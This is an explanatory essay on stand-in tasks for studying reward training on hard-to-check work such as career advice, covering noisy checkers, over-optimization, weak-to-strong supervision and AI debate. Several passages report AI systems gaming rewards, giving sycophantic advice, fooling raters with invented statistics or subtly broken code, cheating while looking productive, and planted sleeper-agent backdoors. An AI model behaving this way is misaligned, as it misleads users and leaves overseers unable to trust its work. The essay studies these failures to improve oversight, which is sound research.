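# Choosing stand-in tasks for studying AI training where correctness cannot be checked

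## Why some training has no checkable answers

Developers train AI language models partly by reward. The model writes an answer, a program or a person scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some requests, scoring is simple. If a user asks for 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, a short program can check whether the model's final number is 79.637 and score it one or zero. But a program has no stored answer for "Should I leave my job?", and the person asking may not know even years later whether the advice was good.

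People routinely ask these systems questions like the one about the job. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that in roughly 6% of a large sample of conversations with the company's Claude models, people sought guidance on what to do in their own lives, and that 26% of these conversations concerned work and careers. One of the company's examples of a bad reply is telling a user that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". This is sycophancy, which means agreement or flattery beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant, but the user may well rate such a reply highly.

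Developers face the same difficulty when they train a model to weigh evidence soundly or act on acceptable values. Researchers who study this kind of training often use a stand-in task instead of the one they care about. What they can learn from the stand-in depends on where the rewards come from and why the original task is hard to check.

### How training by reward works

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing and then goes through reward training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, describes the common method. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives a prompt and writes a group of answers to it. A checker gives each answer a reward of one or zero. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard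 deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage", which sets how strongly training pushes the policy towards that answer or away from it. If one answer in a group of five is correct, the average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct answer has an advantage of +2 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. If all five earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

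This procedure runs the same way whether or not the rewards are accurate. Gupta and Joshi note that the algorithm amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a matching final answer or a program that passes its tests. These checks can be inexact. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the correct one but written differently. Even Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem.

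Where no automatic check exists, developers have people compare two answers and pick the better one. Because people are slow and expensive, developers usually use these choices to train a reward model that predicts their preferences and scores the policy's output in their place. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), presents reward models as a way to distil human judgment for open-ended questions. It also lists two problems with them: a reward model inherits the errors of the people whose choices it learned from, and it makes further errors on answers unlike those it has seen. Training too long against such a reward leads to over-optimization, in which the reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

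A developer can also use a model judge, a language model instructed to grade or compare outputs. Anthropic did this to reduce sycophancy about relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each invented scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each response followed Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave.

Developers combine these sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on the language model of that name, describes a system in which fixed rules check logic and code, and language models check answers in science and mathematics. For tasks without such checks, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response, and a response with fabricated citations or overconfident claims gets no reward.

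### Why a task may resist checking

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) uses the usual definitions. A task is verifiable if correctness can be measured objectively against a definitive ground truth, and non-verifiable if the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. These definitions leave out tasks that have a right answer nobody can confirm, and they group quite different difficulties together as "non-verifiable".

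In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a "law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability down into five properties, which give a finer test. The sum and the job question compare on these properties as follows.

| Wei's property | The sum, with an answer key | "Should I leave my job?" |
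|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Advisers differ, and the answer varies with the asker |
| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Yes | Months or years |
| Scalable: many solutions at the same time | Yes | Each person lives through only one choice |
| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | Yes, apart from slips over format | Later happiness has many causes |
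| Continuous reward: solutions are easy to rank | Right or wrong only, though averages over many answers give a finer score | People can rank replies, but rankings vary with who does it |

Wei adds that preparation can make a task easier to check. Marking a competition problem takes work without an answer key but only seconds with one, and a good set of tests likewise makes code faster to check. How much preparation can help depends on why the task is hard to check.

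Sometimes people can check the answers, but doing so takes too much of their time. *benchmarking real work*, an essay on how to test AI systems on realistic tasks, gives the example of asking a software project's maintainers whether they would merge a change that an AI wrote. Somebody with the maintainers' knowledge has to read every change. Wei's example is an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write.

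In other cases a result exists but arrives late. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2021) had people flip a coin when they were undecided about an important decision, such as whether to quit a job. According to 80,000 Hours' *Randomised experiment*, a summary of the study, 22,500 people did so, and Levitt followed up after two and six months. People whose coin flip favoured a change were more likely to make one, and were happier six months later than those whose flip favoured staying put. This is evidence about whether undecided people should quit, on average, but it arrived half a year after the decision, and a training run that needs thousands of scores today cannot wait that long. It also doesn't show how the other choice would have turned out for any one person, which is why Levitt needed the coin. Some late results are also dangerous to collect. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating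 capabilities*, a note written for AISI's alignment team, compares them to the results of a drug trial on patients, which is the most direct test and very informative, but if the drug fails the patient is already dead.

Experts may also disagree. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, give the example of deciding what a research paper implies. Two competent readers can accept every number in it and draw different conclusions. A larger panel will at least show how opinion divides, and it will average out accidental disagreements.

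For other tasks, the right answer depends on the person. Someone with a year's savings and someone with a new mortgage may need opposite replies to the same question about the same job. Asking them is a partial remedy, because the model gets only the user's side. Anthropic also found that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of those without pushback.

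### When the judges themselves are wrong

More money, more patience, a larger panel or a longer talk with the user would each ease one of these difficulties, but none of them helps when human judges are systematically wrong, meaning that their errors lean the same way. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of supporting evidence, so polling more of the leading experts would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

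This differs in kind from ordinary disagreement, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose 101 judges vote independently on whether an answer is correct. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, and adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely.

Reward training has the same turning point. Gupta and Joshi explain that a checker's random errors multiply the learning signal by J, which equals one minus the share of wrong answers the checker accepts, minus the share of correct answers it rejects. If both shares are 40%, J is 0.2, and theory predicts that the policy still improves, but slowly. If both are 60%, J is −0.2, and training drives the policy away from correct answers. Below the turning point, training can still work despite a good deal of random error. In *An Imperfect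 Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) added random noise to the rewards of a model learning to code. At noise rates up to 20%, the model's average score stayed within one percentage point of its score with clean rewards, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses.

Human judges are rarely wrong about most of the answers they see, but that low error rate may not last, because training changes the mix of answers the model produces. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums like the one above, using a checker with specific faults planted in it. Moderate random errors only delayed learning. So did a fault that rejected correct answers in one format, because the model learned to avoid that format. When the checker rewarded any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text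 followed by an arbitrary number, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its sound arithmetic, and its accuracy stalled at a middling level. Egashira and colleagues stress that the error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes, and that collapse can follow even when the checker at first accepts very few wrong answers.

The judges' faults were artificial and the task was simple, but the mechanism does not depend on either. If a judge is right nine times in ten but always believes confident prose, a policy can learn to exploit that fault by writing confidently, and the judge's accuracy will fall as it does.

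In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that the AI systems he works with seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing it, especially where the work is hard to check. When he had other copies of the model review the work, their ratings could be surprisingly poorly correlated with actual progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. This is one researcher's experience, mostly with two Claude models on unusually difficult tasks. He suspects, but has not shown, that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check work.

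### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues use terms that distinguish disagreement from systematic error. They take the words "crisp" and "fuzzy" from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who wrote about the subject in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in November 2024. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

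The main concern is the judgment that an AI system is safe to deploy. Ten research papers might each give some evidence that a new system is not secretly working against its developers. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may all fail at once. A reviewer could therefore check each paper correctly and still misjudge the combined evidence. In physics, later experiments led scientists to abandon the idea of the aether, but a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous system is safe may find out only by deploying it.

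It is not always obvious how hard a task is to check. Bowkis and colleagues count writing as fuzzy but easy to supervise because, they say, people can give a reliable training signal for it. Greenblatt puts conceptual and writing tasks among the hardest to check, and finds that models barely seem to try at them. These researchers may mean different kinds of writing, since it is easier for a reader to tell whether a story held her attention than whether an essay's argument is sound. How hard stories are to check affects how much an experiment on them can reveal about harder cases.

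### Stand-in tasks, training proxies and targets

The target task is the one researchers ultimately care about but cannot check, and a stand-in task is one they use in its place to study training methods. For hard-to-supervise targets, Bowkis and colleagues want stand-ins with known answers and suggest two sources. The first is work that specialists can mark but non-specialists cannot, which lets researchers test whether a method helps the non-specialists. Experiments of this design are called sandwiching. The second is research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ends. Both sources provide a reference verdict, which is whatever a study treats as the truth when scoring results. Experimenters keep this verdict out of the training signal so that the policy learns only from the imperfect judge.

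Unlike a stand-in, a training proxy is an easier task on which developers train the model itself, in the hope that the skill carries over. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the target is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the training proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. This proxy fails if the model becomes good at predicting those results but no better at designing new tests. A stand-in fails if the training methods that do best on it are not the ones that do best on the target. Stories could therefore be a useful stand-in for career advice, even if a model that writes excellent stories gives poor advice, provided the same faults in a reward spoil both. Choosing either kind of task is difficult because nobody can directly measure success on the target.

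The job question also contains at least three targets: judgment, advice and values. The model has to judge whether the employer is likely to fail within a year, which has a true answer even if no one can confirm it yet. It also has to advise this particular person on what to do. That advice has to fit their circumstances and aims, and they may or may not follow it. Anthropic says that what good guidance from AI means, and how to measure it, remains open. How far the model should defer to the person's wishes when it expects them to regret the choice is a question of values, and it may have no hidden answer. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* suggests that a concept such as human values might have no exact definition, and that a definition that works in one setting may stop working in another. An experiment with a concealed right answer can therefore test judgment quite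 directly, but it takes further argument to show how the results apply to values.

Researchers have used four stand-ins in particular. In debate, AI models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and in many experiments the researchers know the correct answer and count how often the judge reaches it. Creative writing has no correct answer, so it is judged by readers or by reward models that predict what readers prefer. Personalization means fitting responses to a particular user, so the natural standard is that user's opinion of the result. Open-ended advice is the most similar to the question about the job, and researchers assess it either against written criteria or by what happens to the people who receive it.

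## What makes a stand-in task informative

Suppose a researcher uses a stand-in task to find out whether a model judge can train a policy to give good career advice. What she learns about advice depends on the task, the judge, the length of training and the quality of the scores she uses at the end.

### Measuring what a method recovers

The usual score for such an experiment comes from research at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor. They first trained a small model on correct answers and used its predictions on new questions as labels, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. Performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three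 results. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later paper on the same problem, gives the formula as:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, then the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it reached the ceiling despite the supervisor's mistakes.

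On standard language benchmarks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that encouraged confident predictions, even ones that contradicted the labels. They also tested chess puzzles and predicting which ChatGPT replies people would prefer. Results were particularly poor on the preference task, which is the most similar of the three to judging advice.

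Other researchers define PGR slightly differently. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), which uses a stronger model in place of a human expert, sets zero at the policy's performance before training, so a PGR of zero means that training achieved nothing. Ye and Benton set the ceiling by hand, because training on the expert's own scores for too long made the outputs lose their variety. A PGR of 0.8 in one study is therefore not directly comparable with 0.8 in another.

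### A reference verdict better than the reward

Every term in the PGR formula is a score from the reference verdict. If that verdict has the same faults as the reward, exploiting those faults will raise PGR and look like progress.

In *SpecBench* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, researchers let the agents see one set of tests and withheld another. Strong and weak models alike scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the weaker models did substantially worse on the hidden ones. Judged by the visible tests alone, the models would have seemed about equally good.

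The reference must be right where the reward is wrong, which high overall accuracy doesn't guarantee. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading model judges erred together so often that they were worth about two independent votes. In another study they cite, policies trained against one judge learned to produce outputs that also fooled the "gold" judge meant to supply the true score. A bigger model is therefore a weaker safeguard than a different kind of reference, such as a known answer.

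The researcher also has to make training decisions without using the correct answers. Burns and colleagues tried stopping training at the step where accuracy, measured against the correct answers, was highest. On the language benchmarks, this raised PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with using the weak labels to choose the stopping point. They point out that this is not a valid method. Someone training for a real target has no correct answers to use in deciding when to stop.

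### A supervisor whose mistakes the policy can learn

An experiment is too easy if the supervisor makes only random mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that as long as J, the multiplier for random errors, stays above zero, noise mainly affects how long learning takes. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of a model's mathematics questions. Its accuracy still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when no rewards were flipped. This is reassuring about careless judges, but it has little bearing on career advice, where judges may share a bias toward, say, confident replies.

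The arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which a faulty checker rewarded particular words, help explain when a patterned fault does harm. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy followed the product of how often the policy initially produced the rewarded feature and how large an advantage the feature brought. When a fault gave the reward only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, because the advantage was too small.

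The policy's ability matters too, since a policy that never produces the feature cannot learn that it is rewarded. A small model may train safely against a judge that a larger model would learn to fool. The supervisor in a stand-in experiment should therefore be weaker than the policy or have a bias the policy can find. Otherwise a method can pass just because the policy was unable to exploit the supervisor.

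Even when the supervisor in a stand-in task is weaker than the model it trains, its mistakes may differ in kind from those a person would make. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they were trained to copy every label. They warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Language models learn from human writing and are likely to become very good at predicting what people will say, including their errors, but their training does not prepare them to imitate a small model. If human errors are easier to copy, experiments that use small models as supervisors will overstate how well the same methods work with people.

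### Room to improve

If the policy already performs close to its ceiling, every method looks much the same. With a baseline of 88% and a ceiling of 90%, a one-point difference due to chance moves PGR by 50 percentage points. At the other extreme, a policy that cannot do the task at all gets the same low reward for every answer, so it learns nothing.

The task must also leave room for improvement that only a good reward can produce. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on rewards assigned at random. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points under correct rewards. Models from two other families improved little or got worse under the random rewards.

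Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model of similar size did so in 3.8%. Another is that a quirk of the algorithm strengthened a useful habit the model already had. Either way, a researcher who tried a new kind of reward on this model alone could have credited the reward with gains it did not cause. Gupta and Joshi recommend running random rewards as a comparison and testing more than one family of models.

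Burns and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own results. Their strong models had probably been trained on human answers to similar questions, so the weak labels only had to bring out knowledge the models already had. Abilities that don't appear in human text may be harder to bring out.

### Why early gains can reverse

A method can also look good because training stopped early. Ye and Benton derive a formula that predicts how a single training step changes the quality of the policy's answers. The formula uses each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the prompt. This isn't divided by the standard deviation because that would only change the size of the step.

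The quantity of interest is the expected expert reward, meaning the average score that an expert would give the policy's answers. It equals the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its expert reward. Training alters only the probabilities, so:

change in expected expert reward = sum of (change in probability × expert reward)

The expert does not control those changes. The policy trains on a proxy reward, such as the scores of a weaker judge. Ye and Benton make the simplifying assumption that one step changes each answer's probability in proportion to its current probability and its proxy advantage. With η for the size of the step:

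change in probability ≈ η × probability × proxy advantage

Putting the second line into the first gives:

change in expected expert reward ≈ η × average of (expert reward × proxy advantage)

The average is first over the answers the policy currently gives to each prompt, and then over prompts. The proxy can rank many answers wrongly and still be useful, as long as the answers it scores higher are, on balance, ones the expert also favours.

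Suppose a policy answers "Should I leave my job?" with one of four replies, each a quarter of the time. The proxy is a judge that gives higher scores to more decisive replies. The expert likes decisiveness only up to a point.

| Reply | Proxy score | Proxy advantage | Expert score | Expert score × proxy advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: changes the subject | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B: lists general pros and cons | 2 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
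| C: asks about savings and suggests finding another job first | 3 | +0.5 | 3 | +1.5 |
| D: says to resign tomorrow, and adds some useful interview tips | 4 | +1.5 | 1 | +1.5 |

The last column averages +0.5, so the first step should raise the average expert score. With η at 0.1, the score rises from 1.5 to 1.55, the chance of reply D rises from 25% to 28.75%, and the chance of reply A falls to 21.25%.

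But the judge scores reply D highest, and a policy trained for long enough will give only that reply. The expert scores it 1, below the starting average. We can trace what happens in between with a formula from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). Exponential tilting, an idealized version of reward training, multiplies each answer's original probability by e raised to the power of β times its proxy score, then rescales the results to add up to one. A larger β represents harder training.

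| Point in training | Chance of A, B, C, D | Average proxy score | Average expert score | Correlation of proxy and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (β = 0) | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 2.50 | 1.50 | +0.40 |
| Best point (β ≈ 0.48) | 10.6%, 17.1%, 27.6%, 44.7% | 3.07 | 1.62 | 0 |
| Back to the starting quality (β ≈ 1.10) | 2.5%, 7.5%, 22.5%, 67.5% | 3.55 | 1.50 | −0.47 |
| End (very large β) | 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | 4.00 | 1.00 | None: only one reply is left |

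At first, the resignation reply mostly replaces the even worse evasive reply. Once the evasive reply is rare, the resignation reply can become more common only by replacing better replies, which is over-optimization. The proxy score rises throughout, so the training signal doesn't show when this happens. If the ceiling is a policy that always gives reply C (a score of 3) and the baseline is the untrained policy, stopping at the best point gives a PGR of about 0.08, and training to the end gives −0.33.

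Ye and Benton track the advantage correlation, a version of the correlation in the last column that they calculate for each prompt and then average. It fell during training, as it does here. Among judges built in similar ways, those with a higher correlation at the start usually made better rewards, but a positive value did not guarantee a gain. One likely reason is that the derivation treats answers as independent, while an update to a real network changes the probabilities of many answers at once.

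Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn the same idea into a definition. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some starting policy, and reward hacking as optimizing the proxy until the true reward is lower than it was under that policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars move the way human drivers normally move them. The correlation broke down under optimization in their simulations of traffic, pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in the training of a language model. By their definition, the job example becomes reward hacking only after the expert's average drops below 1.5, although quality has been falling since its peak of 1.62. A study that compares only the first and last checkpoints could therefore miss a lot of over-optimization.

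### How long a result lasts

Researchers had often noticed this rise and fall before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. As they optimized against the smaller models, the score from the large model, which they called the gold score, rose and then fell.

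One of their two methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. For this method they found that the gold score followed a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the resulting answers have moved from the original policy's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α sets the early gain and β the later loss; this β is unrelated to the one in exponential tilting. The gold score peaks when d equals α/(2β), and the gain is gone when d reaches twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

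The shape of the curve is also evidence about its cause. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, bell-shaped random noise. Picking the top-scoring answers would partly select for luck, so the real gain would be smaller than the apparent one, but Gao and colleagues prove that it would never become a loss. Something else must therefore cause the fall, and they expect it is mainly optimization pushing the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. The judge in the job example makes this mistake about decisiveness.

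Aouad and colleagues later measured how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best attainable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were exactly proportional to this quantity, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. Their theory also suggests that once the divergence from the original policy passes roughly the logarithm of the number of comparisons, moving further brings no additional gain and risks over-optimization. They chose among sampled answers and did not train a policy, so these figures are a better guide to the shape of the curve than to when to stop training.

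A comparison of two methods at a single length of training may therefore measure one before its peak and the other after it. Several results that Gupta and Joshi collected show how long a study may have to run. A reward based on the model's own certainty held up for 150 steps in one study but collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. When researchers planted eight biases in model judges, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting six of them and never exploited the other two, so a 50-step experiment would have detected no exploitation. Repeating runs matters too, because in another experiment 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed.

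### A shared cause of failure

A task can have an excellent reference verdict, an exploitable judge, plenty of room to improve and a long training run, and still reveal nothing about career advice. For example, a mathematics checker might reject "1/2" because the answer key has "0.5". That failure is real and easy to measure, but it has no equivalent in career advice, which has no answer key. A checker that rewards confident wording is more relevant, because people who ask for advice may well reward it too.

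The faults in an experiment may also be too superficial, even when they look like the right ones. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* makes this objection about research on scheming, where a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Since nobody has a confirmed schemer to study, researchers deliberately train models to misbehave. Sleeper agents act normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, while password-locked models perform well only when the prompt contains a password.

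Stand-ins for scheming have sometimes been surprisingly easy to detect or remove. Simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity could detect sleeper agents, and small sleeper agents stopped responding to their trigger after ordinary further training. This might mean that real scheming would be easy to remove too, or that a habit added in a brief round of training is shallower than one a model develops over its whole training.

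The same doubt applies to reward experiments with planted faults, such as a checker that rewards the word "python". But unplanted faults have produced similar collapses, which is some evidence against the doubt. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a model judge had an unintended weakness for phrases that introduce a chain of reasoning. After the policy was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". So the collapse in the planted cases is not merely an artefact of planting. Still, this fault was crude enough for anyone reading the outputs to notice, whereas some readers would miss the fault in advice that is fluent, agreeable and slightly wrong.

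Redwood Research suggests studying habits that models already have. In one proposed experiment, researchers would collect some examples of a model's reward hacking or sycophancy, train the model against them, and then measure whether the habit weakened in general or only in cases like the examples. Researchers would have less control, since nobody knows exactly where the habit came from, but the habit would be ingrained to a realistic degree. Sycophancy is also one of the things that go wrong in advice.

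### Checking a stand-in against a target nobody can score

A shared cause is the hardest condition to establish, and the difficulty is clearest for training proxies, where the skill itself has to carry over. Bowkis and colleagues divide this into three claims. Suppose a developer trains a model to forecast company news, where answers arrive within weeks, in the hope that it will become a better judge of people's career prospects. The claims would be:

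1. Performance on the training proxy reliably indicates performance on the target, so models that forecast better also judge careers better.
2. This link survives the move from training to real use, where people ask about firms and situations that the training did not cover.
3. The performance itself survives that move, so the model keeps forecasting well.

Each claim can fail while the others hold. The first would fail if the model became an expert on quarterly earnings but learned nothing about careers. The second would fail if forecasting and career judgment were correlated for large listed companies, which dominate the training data, but not for the family businesses that some users work for.

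Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about the second and third claims, because there are promising techniques for handling a change of setting, such as continuing to train on data from real use. Continued training should help most with the third claim, since the outcomes of new forecasts will keep becoming known. But those outcomes won't show whether good forecasting still goes with good career judgment.

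To confirm the first claim, the developer would have to score several models on the target, but the proxy was needed only because nobody can do that. The researcher with a stand-in has the same problem, because she can't know that the stand-in ranks methods correctly without ranking them on the target.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. One is to understand generalization, meaning how training on one task affects performance on another, well enough to predict it, so that nobody would need to score the target task. This understanding is still some way off. For example, Burns and colleagues list as an open question why their weak labels worked so much better for language benchmarks than for people's preferences between replies.

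*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests some of the hopes for generalization by examining methods that draw true answers out of a model using labels from an easier task or no labels at all. Earlier studies had reported good results, but Canavan and colleagues suspected that the test data were too tidy. In one experiment, the model had to tell a correct solution to a mathematics problem from an incorrect one, while the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. In another, most or all of the training examples were of one kind, as they would be for someone looking for rare malicious code. A third mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would express less confidence about the opinions.

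No method did reliably well on any of these challenges. When a statement had both a truth value and a political leaning, most methods picked up the leaning, even if the prompt asked about truth. Combining several methods helped only partly. These results show that success on tidy data is a poor basis for predicting whether generalization from easy tasks will work. They don't show that it must fail, because the experiments used fairly small models that answered without reasoning first, and did not involve training by reward. Requests for advice are untidy in the same ways, since the question usually reveals the user's own view and some questions have no correct answer.

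The other option is to get better at scoring the target. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and it usually means splitting a hard judgment into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues raise two difficulties. First, some parts will still call for judgment, though splitting still helps if each part is easier than the whole. Second, combining the parts raises the same problem as the ten safety papers with a shared assumption. Suppose one reviewer finds a 20% chance that the user's employer will fail, and another finds a 20% chance that the user could not get a similar job. If these risks are independent, the chance of both is 4%. If the same industry downturn would cause both, the chance is 20%.

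Stand-ins with known answers can test either approach. For example, researchers could check whether a theory of generalization predicts which training proxies help with research problems that scientists solved after the model's training cutoff. If the results are good, researchers must still assume that they carry over to problems without known answers, and no experiment can remove that assumption. Bad results are easier to interpret. Redwood Research reasons that if training a model out of reward hacking takes a very large number of examples, nobody should be optimistic about training away scheming. Similarly, if a policy learns to fool its judge on a task where experts can expose the deception, developers have little reason to trust the same method for career advice, unless something about the stand-in made the judge easier to fool.

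## Debate experiments that hide the answer, and debates that have none

The most dependable reference verdict is an already established answer. In a hidden-answer experiment, neither the judge nor the policy sees that answer. The policy learns much as it would from ratings of career advice, where correctness can't be checked, but the researchers can count how often the judge is wrong.

### What models learn from human approval

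Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this design in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* to study what a model learns when its reward imitates human approval. In the reading comprehension task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five readers with no time limit had already established the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every official test, of which there were 34 on average.

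The reward imitated the judgment of a person short on time. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's ratings of similar arguments and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programming, people in a pilot study usually tried two or three simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed its two easiest official tests. This crude rule correlated at 0.59 with people's verdicts, not far below the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

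35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program judged outputs from the models before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, reward from ratings of arguments | Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
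|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers people approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of people's verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the first column, people choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

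The reward seems to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The raters had not become careless, since the programmers among them spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Training changed the kind of mistake the models made. Before training, a model's argument for a wrong answer might contradict itself or cite irrelevant evidence. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and one persuaded a rater with invented statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, so raters relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

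This experiment also supports Redwood Research's doubt about planted faults. The kind of classifier that detects sleeper agents did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model, whose misleading behavior nobody had planted.

The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and the raters had only minutes. With more time, the raters would presumably have caught many of the errors, because untimed readers had established the right answers. But someone who rates a chatbot's career advice may also spend only a minute on it, and has no passage to check it against.

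### How a debate works

AI debate adds an opponent that gains by exposing such mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way of training models, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a simple version at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training by reward with a model judge.) It has four steps:

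1. A generator receives a mathematics problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. A critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model judge reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does so eight times. The generator's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the remainder. If six of the eight verdicts favour the generator, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25.
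4. Training updates a single model that plays both parts, while the judge stays the same.

In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the generator's first answer matters once training is over. Developers would then discard the critic, whose job is to make the reward more accurate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth of the case. The critic may therefore lie without breaking the protocol, as long as the generator still does best by being right.

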